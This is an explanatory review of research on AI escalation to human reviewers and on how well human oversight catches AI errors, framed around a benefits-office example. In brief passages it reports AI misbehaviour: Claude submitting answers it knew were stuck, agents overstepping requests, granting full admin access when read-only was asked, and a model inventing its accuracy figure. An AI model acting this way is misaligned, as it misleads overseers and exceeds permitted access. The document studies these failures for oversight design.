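Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, distinguish between the calibration and the discrimination of a system's reported confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. If a system is well calibrated, answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. They measure it by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence.

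A confidence trigger needs both calibration and discrimination. Suppose the system is right on 80% of claims and reports 80% confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but any cut-off will send the caseworker either all the claims or none. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* finds that calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models, while discrimination has improved on some tests and worsened on others. Better calibration has therefore not reliably made it easier to pick out the answers that need review.

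An office can correct for a system that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if the system's confidence is ten points too high, a 75% threshold works as a 65% one, and raising it to 85% corrects the error. Confident errors are harder to correct. If the system reports 98% on a wrong refusal and also on thousands of correct payments, a cut-off high enough to catch the refusal will also send the payments to the caseworker. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion for models that escalate to stronger models. He proves a limit on the extra loss from bad decisions that depends on how well calibrated the confidence estimates are, and he calls "confidently wrong" predictions the binding failure. An office should therefore improve the confidence estimate before refining the cut-off, and keep at least one trigger for review that does not use confidence.

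### Where models set the threshold

A language model can also decide whether to escalate without reporting a number. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models do this, including small and larger ones from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen family. All are well behind the leading models of late 2026. In the four main tasks, drawn from large sets of recorded data, the models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had rated higher.

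In each trial, the model first made a prediction, usually with a hint about how accurate a simple rule was for that type of case. One hint was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy in the hint to find the point at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

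Every model escalated less as the accuracy stated in the hint rose, but the accuracy at which a model would escalate half its cases ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. On their fitted lines, those last two would escalate more than half their cases even if the hint stated perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. GPT-5-nano had a higher threshold than the larger GPT-5-mini, at 91%, while the larger of the two Qwen models had the higher threshold, at 81% against 56%.

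Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% is right only if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and one of 91% only if it costs about eleven times as much. An office that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would therefore change how heavily it weighs a wrong decision against staff time, probably without noticing.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it then escalated. This implied accuracy was higher than the real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it was as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments. An office that checked only the average would send too many claims of one type to its caseworkers and too few of another.

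Instructions helped some models. With the correct threshold set at 75%, the smaller Qwen model made the right choice between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Telling it that an error was four times as bad as escalating raised this only to 64%, and letting it reason at length made no difference, but doing both raised it to 79%. For GPT-5-mini, the statement about errors alone raised the figure from 65% to 76%, and combining it with lengthy reasoning raised it to 87%.

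Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, had a larger effect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the smaller Qwen model to read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost and then choose. Afterwards it made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which they had left out of the training. Without the hint, its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks they checked. It still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. When an error cost four times as much as escalation, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule to a given p, but not to estimate p. In a benefits office, the trader's bank statements come without a hint, and estimating p is the difficult part.

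The scoring also limits what the experiment can show about contested cases. In most of the tasks, a prediction counts as right if it matches what a person chose or recorded. A model that disagreed with an unfair loan refusal would be marked wrong, and the scoring would give no reason to escalate a refusal that the model predicted correctly. Escalation of this kind protects claimants when a decision departs from past practice, but not when the past practice was itself questionable.

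DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju report in an appendix that they gave six of the models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models escalated 68–100% of these, and the accuracy hint made little difference. This is some evidence that models recognise a moral conflict when a question states one openly. The conflict in the late claim is less obvious, since the claim may reach the system as two dates and a sentence about a sick parent.

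### Noticing that something is missing

An AI system can also escalate a case by asking someone who knows the answer. The trader's claim should be handled this way, because one letter from his brother might settle it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this skill on 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They took tasks that leading models could already do and created 1,131 "blockers", almost four per task on average. Of these, 42% were missing a necessary fact, 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictions. One task was to count "quick pit stops", but it didn't define how short a quick stop is.

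The model could ask questions of a simulated colleague, another language model that had the answers. The colleague gave the answer if a question addressed a blocker, and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. The tasks were almost impossible to complete by guessing, since reference models without the colleague could pass no more than 5% of the time.

The table shows how often each model, all of them from early 2026, solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

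| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, model must ask | Software, full information | Software, model must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops overstate how often the models miss any one blocker, because a single unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Trinh and colleagues therefore also report recall, the share of blockers that the model's questions resolved, and precision, the share of its questions that addressed a blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% on queries and 35% on software.

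Their main measure, Ask-F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't score well by asking about everything. A model that resolved four of five blockers by asking fifty questions, with a precision of 8%, would score only 14.5%. The best score in the study was 57.5%, for Claude Opus 4.6 on queries. An escalation policy with low recall would leave hard cases that no person sees, and one with low precision would have caseworkers spend their time on unnecessary questions.

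When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description for the database queries but no access to the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun. An office that sorts claims on arrival would have the same difficulty with the trader, whose application looks complete until someone adds up his deposits.

*HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes how the model families failed in different ways. GPT models tended to build on a wrong belief without noticing the gap, and Gemini's questions were often too vague. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The EDPS warns about this behaviour, and it occurred here even though the model could ask questions.

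The researchers improved the skill by rewarding a 32-billion-parameter model for questions that addressed a blocker and penalising it for irrelevant or repeated ones. Its Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on database queries and 17 on software tasks, and it solved more of both. Training on one type of task also helped with the other, which suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps in databases.

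In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave the tasks to commercial coding agents in May 2026. Together, better guidance on when to ask and an extra tool for asking raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's only from 3% to 15%. Wording that helped one product could make another worse, so an office that changes products has to retest its escalation instructions.

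Newer models do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7. These older models' scores differ from those in the original study, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.7 (35.3 compared with 41.7), although their margins of error overlap. The claim that leading models hardly ever know when to ask was fair in early 2026 but is now out of date for this kind of task.

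It is less clear how far the improvement carries over to an office, because every gap in HiL-Bench matters, whereas many gaps in a real file do not. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), in *LHAW*, separate missing details that decide the outcome from harmless ones, because each question interrupts someone. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether models can tell the two kinds apart. In 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, four leading models uncovered only slightly more of the facts that changed the best plan (39–52%) than of similarly worded facts that made no difference (32–41%).

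Real people are also less helpful than simulated ones. In sessions with 19 participants, Zhou found that 43% of people's replies to a faulty plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. A system that asks the trader about his deposits may get an answer about something else, and it then has to detect that its question is still unanswered.

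HiL-Bench also leaves out contested cases by design. Trinh and colleagues accepted a blocker only if it had a single, unambiguous resolution, so a model could score 100% without ever escalating a question on which informed people disagree. The trader's claim meets that condition, but the late claim does not.

### What happens in everyday use

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how often its agent, Claude Code, stops to ask the user something. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Another 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to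 get approval before acting.

This is encouraging, because it comes from real work and shows the agent asking more often on harder tasks. But the data cover only the questions the agent asked, not the times it should have asked and didn't, so they are compatible with the low recall that Trinh and colleagues measured around the same time. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers. Claude also classified the sessions itself, and most of them involved software.

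The same publication reports that people are less involved in the harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% of actions on highly complex ones. Anthropic says the likely reasons are that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. In Claude Code, which by default asks permission for each action, new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them may have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The gap between 87% and 67% is only indirect evidence about hard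 cases, because a long programming task can be complex without being ambiguous or contested.

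## Do people who must approve everything catch the errors?

An office that can't tell which claims are hard could send all of them to the caseworker, including the trader's claim and the late claim. This helps only if she notices when an answer is wrong. Studies of people in her position are mostly discouraging, although some groups of reviewers have done much better than others.

### How approval becomes a habit

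Suppose the caseworker must approve the system's answer on every easy claim, 1% of those answers are wrong, and a proper check takes five minutes. She would spend more than eight hours checking for each error she found. On the other 99 files, clicking "approve" without reading would have produced the same letter. According to the EDPS, it is well documented that people who supervise machines become less vigilant when errors are rare.

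The number of requests adds to the problem. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, so developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the same person has to both pursue a goal with the agent and judge whether each of its steps is accurate and safe. Researchers call it "approval fatigue" when users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

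Some users give up reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, and some of those users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Another problem, in 31 reports, was that the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

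In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely these people scrutinised an agent depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, how much time they had and what the action could do. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

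A ready-made answer also changes the task. A caseworker who decides a claim from scratch has to look at the evidence before writing a decision, but one who is given a recommendation to refuse can stop as soon as refusal looks plausible. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by an AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

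Finally, many procedures make it harder to disagree with the system than to agree. Approving takes a click, but an official who overrides the system may have to write a reason, get a supervisor's consent and risk blame if the system turns out to have been right. Asking for reasons is sensible, since officials shouldn't overturn decisions on a whim. But if only disagreement needs a reason, a caseworker who is behind with her files saves time by agreeing.

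### One dangerous command in each session

A study Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how often people catch a planted error. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

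The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
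| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the check and the tester could each have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the check did alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only about 5% of the 116 it missed. Six is a small number, and testers who saw only those 116 prompts might have read them more carefully. Still, the figures don't support the hope that a person who approves everything will make up for the machine's mistakes.

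The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit would explain the fall, but testers who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which could account for part of it. Even early in a session, testers missed about five of every six dangerous commands, so shorter sessions alone would not have solved the problem.

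Under the cost rule for escalation, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors has the same effect as a perfect reviewer who costs more than seven times as much. For a reviewer who catches 5%, the equivalent perfect reviewer costs twenty times as much.

The true figure for everyday work could be higher or lower than the study's. The testers were not working in their own code or on real projects, so a careless approval could not destroy anything they cared about, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. All the commands were clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't show how well people or the check would handle doubtful ones. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped by mistake. That count matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands.

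Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the figures while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans, and it promotes the feature as a way to let Claude work longer without interruption. Even if the testers had caught four times as many commands, though, they would have caught 54%, compared with the check's 89%. Simon Willison, a developer who does not work for Anthropic, accepts the main comparison in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) and agrees that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he notes that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

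Records of real work support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have done so because their work was riskier.

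### Refusing plans and approving commands

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic concludes that many users click through individual prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

As with agreement on easy files, the 97% approval rate could not establish this on its own, because careful users would also approve almost everything if dangerous commands were rare. The figure also leaves out commands that users have allowed to run without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

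The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that this product's users are willing to disagree with it. A plan covers a whole piece of work and describes it in terms the user can compare with what she wanted. She may not know what a long shell command does, but she can see that a plan would rewrite the wrong part of the program. Similarly, a benefits office might get more thought from its caseworker by asking her one question about how to treat a trader's irregular income than by having her approve 40 entries from his bank statement.

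The contrast doesn't prove that people review plans well. Nobody counted how many plans deserved rejection, so 39% could be far too low or far too high. Users may have rejected many of the plans because they wanted a different approach, which is a normal part of planning. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful than other users. A fairer comparison would be to put a known flaw into some plans, as the tester study did with commands, and count how many people noticed.

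*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is hopeful about such changes in how people supervise agents. It infers that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing, based on Anthropic's earlier data showing that experienced users approve fewer actions by hand but interrupt more. That is plausible, and the figures on plans fit it. But reviewing plans can catch only the errors visible in them. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude was asked to give someone read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. A person could have approved the task and still needed to stop that step.

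### When errors are common

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, a second left those decisions to a model, and a third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

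The people who judged every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the agent's overreach than the people who set rules. Yan's counts imply that the rule-setters blocked about 40% of it, which puts the approvers at about 60%. The comparison with Anthropic's testers is loose, because an unrequested purchase isn't the same as a dangerous command. Yan's participants had clear advantages. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so anyone looking for it soon found some, and the day ended after 18 prompts. The prompts also described each action in plain language.

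In Yan's study, the rule-setters saw fewer prompts than the approvers, an average of 10.9 compared with 18, but they approved overreach more often than any other group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133. The three designs differed in several ways, so Yan cannot say which difference mattered. Still, an office that reduces the number of approvals can't assume that its staff will review the rest more carefully.

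Frequent errors do not guarantee good review either. In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised trial, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Neely (2026) summarises its results in *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on AI governance. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI, and the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Without being prompted, just 12.5% of them mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and a direct question from the researchers raised this to 37.5%.

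These physicians did not approve the AI's answers automatically. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so copying it would have scored zero, and their 58% accuracy means they rejected its answer more often than they accepted it. In the first block, copying it would have scored about 90%, better than the 81% they achieved. They therefore lost accuracy both by rejecting correct answers in the first block and by accepting wrong ones in the last. The last block was also harder because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and images, so the AI's wrong answers may not account for all of the decline.

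Some of the physicians had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Designers often propose this to counter automation bias, and the EDPS suggests that auditors consider it. It did not improve performance in this trial. In the final block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. One small trial doesn't show that judging first does harm, but an office that adopts the practice should check whether it works there.

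Neely notes that the trial tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the system failed far more abruptly than most systems do. The last limitation does little to support the case for oversight, because if most of the physicians missed a fall from 90% to zero, they would probably have missed a slower decline too.

### Disagreeing with the wrong answers

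The physicians' results suggest that how often reviewers disagree with an AI is a poor guide to whether they are right to. A much larger experiment on discrimination, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates this. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

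Some participants decided alone. Others saw grades from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told them which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI that tendency disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. Neither the professionals' involvement nor an explicit warning filtered out the bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes in the Commission's summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

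The professionals did not simply rubber-stamp the AI's recommendations. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would help. They overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences about applicants, and they overrode the fair AI as readily as the biased one. A manager who looked only at the override rate would mistake this for independent judgement.

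The stakes were low, with average payments of €6.00 for the human-resources professionals and €4.40 for the bankers, and the participants knew only a short list of characteristics about the applicants. Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest that the problem also exists outside the experiment. These 13 tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and said they seldom learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

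### Fewer than one change in a hundred

In the Polish job centres mentioned earlier, the pressures to agree with the software were part of the procedure. The software used the answers to 24 questions to assign each unemployed person to one of three profiles. About a third were put in the third profile, for which most offices had nothing to offer. They could not appeal the result, but a job counsellor could change it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases.

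To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification. The software displayed a warning that it registered all changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Accepting the profile required nothing. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

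The counsellors agreed with the system more than 99% of the time, but this did not mean that they trusted it. In an official evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

The 0.58% also understates how much the counsellors influenced the results, because they entered the answers to 16 of the 24 questions themselves. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, and homelessness was not among the 22 possible answers. One counsellor told the researchers that she chose "too much competition" if the person's only problem seemed to be the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person was put in the third profile whatever the score. Staff were using their judgement on cases the designers had not foreseen, but the software recorded no disagreement,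 and the unemployed person could not see or contest that judgement.

A later study of the same system, *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers have concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. According to the study, policy, the organisation, professional standards and the technology influence what frontline staff can oversee. The Polish figures support this. Training the counsellors to resist automation bias would not have given them more than five minutes per interview or removed the need to defend every change. After criticism from auditors and campaigners and a ruling by the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

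### What the child-welfare screeners had

The best contrary evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the tool scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or higher, it flagged the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

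The county later discovered that a fault had caused some scores to be calculated from wrong inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared this with what the workers had seen and done. This let them study real mistakes in serious cases, where researchers could not ethically have planted any.

The workers investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case or offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the rest. The workers who decided which cases to investigate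 seem to have picked out families who needed help, regardless of the displayed score.

This is a partial success. Workers still followed the mistaken flag more often than not, and there was little sign that they noticed when the tool had overestimated the risk, except at the highest scores. A "mistake" here means a score that differs from what the tool would have calculated with correct inputs, so the comparison does not measure how well workers caught errors the tool would have made anyway.

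De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' conditions, so their explanation is tentative. They give most weight to the workers' direct access to the call itself and the county's records. When a faulty query gave the tool no child welfare history for a family that had one, the worker could look up the correct history. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no such extra information, because the researchers deliberately gave the AI and the humans the same information about each applicant.

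The Allegheny workers also made the decision themselves and used the score as one input. This may matter more than how hard it is to override the software, since both they and the Polish counsellors faced an obstacle to doing so. The Allegheny workers declined to investigate 34% of the cases their software had marked as mandatory, while the Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. The two figures measure different things, because the county's flag covered only the highest-risk cases, but the gap is very large. The county's limited capacity may also have helped. It investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more, so workers could not approve every investigation the tool favoured.

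Finally, the workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well. The same question applies to the benefits office. Its present caseworker knows what a trader's bank statements usually look like because she decided claims without the system for years, but her successor may have seen such statements only with the system's answer attached.

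## What must a reviewer see to judge an escalated case?

The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County could disregard a faulty score because they had the call and the county's records. An office that escalates a claim has to decide how much material to give its caseworker. It could show her only the system's recommendation, or add a system-written summary or explanation. It could also give her the source documents and the full transcript, which records, in order, what everyone asked and answered and what the system read and did.

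### One claim, shown four ways

Suppose the system escalates the market trader's claim. His bank deposits came to £1,500 more than his declared income, and the office counts gifts as income but not loans. When the system asked him about the difference, he sent a long reply about a bad winter, a broken van and help from his family. The system missed the sentence in the middle that decides the claim: "My brother lent me the £1,500 and I pay him back £100 a month." His bank statements show the monthly payments.

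If the caseworker gets only the recommendation, she sees "Refuse, 71% confidence". She can catch an obviously impossible answer, such as an award above the legal maximum, but she can't tell whether this refusal is right, because it would look the same whether or not the trader had hidden £1,500 of takings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

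With a summary, she learns that deposits exceed declared income by £1,500, that the trader's family helped him through the winter, and that the file contains no loan agreement. She can check whether the recommendation follows from these facts, and she would notice if the system had applied the wrong income limit. But every statement in the summary is true, and nothing in it suggests that anything is missing. She could reasonably conclude that the money was a gift and refuse the claim.

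An explanation gives the reasons for the answer: deposits above declared income, irregular payments and no loan agreement. It would help her if one of the reasons were bad, such as the trader's postcode. The EDPS recommends that systems give a clear rationale so that operators can judge whether the logic is sound. Here the logic is sound given what the system considered, but the explanation covers only those factors, and the loan was not among them.

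With the full transcript and the source documents, she can read the trader's sentence and check it against his bank statements. She could also catch a misread payslip or a confusing question. But she can't see anything that neither the system nor the trader brought up. If the system had never asked about the deposits, she would have no reply to read and would have to contact him herself.

### What summaries leave out

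The best evidence on missing sentences comes from medicine, where AI "scribes" listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors people found in such notes. AI summaries of hospital records also leave out important information. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh, 2026) describes software that flags likely omissions, which was tested on AI summaries of 25 hospital admissions. Two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them accepted. Not all of these would have changed a decision, but a reviewer with only the summary could not have known which ones would.

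A second model that checks the summary against the transcript may not notice what the summary leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested checking models on 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note contained a single planted error and its twin did not. The models scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs, depending on the design, when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%.

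The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the notes without errors. Such checks can help a reviewer, but they would miss most of the summaries that need correcting.

People's summaries are incomplete too. Fox and colleagues also compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts of the same consultations, and by their strict standard every note had at least one material discrepancy. So the caseworker would have a similar problem if a colleague had summarised the trader's file.

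Long before AI, American law dealt with officials who relied on summaries from their staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on discussions with his staff. The Supreme Court held that, if so, he had denied them the "full hearing" that the statute required, because "the one who decides must hear".

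The Court used "hear" to mean that the official must consider the evidence, though he need not sit through the testimony. Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence for him. When the case returned in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the bulky record and read the agents' briefs, and the Court declined to examine how thoroughly he had read them. *Morgan* interpreted one statute, but its principle fits the trader's claim well. The caseworker may use a summary to find her way through the evidence, but not to replace it.

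### Explanations of wrong advice

One experiment casts doubt on a seemingly easier solution, which is to explain the system's reasons to caseworkers so that they might spot the weak ones. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations and made a third of them wrong.

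Some recommendations had no explanation, and some had an empty one that named only the type of data used. Others came with prescribing rules of thumb or a list of four features from the patient's history. Five experts had scored each drug for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0).

| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
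| Right recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong recommendation, rules of thumb | 0.327 |
| Wrong recommendation, list of four features | 0.262 |

The list of features was the easiest explanation to take in, and the only one with which clinicians did significantly worse on wrong advice than on no advice. But more than half of that drop, from 0.357 to 0.262, also occurred when wrong advice came without an explanation. Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between wrong advice with the list and without it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explanations fail to protect people from bad advice than that they make it more harmful.

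Later work has found conditions in which explanations do help. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. A list of reasons for refusing the trader's claim does not make the decision much easier to check, because the caseworker would still have to search the file. Linking each reason to the relevant deposit or message would save her that search, but the links would lead her to the sentence about the loan only if the system had recognised that the sentence mattered.

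### Physicians who had the transcript

The most detailed trial of review with a transcript involves AMIE, a conversational AI from Google that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tests g-AMIE, a guardrailed version that takes a patient's history but leaves all individual medical advice to a physician. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each run once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice. After each interview, g-AMIE or the clinician wrote a structured note and a draft message to the patient.

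Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews. Their screen showed the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. They could edit the note and the message, then send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

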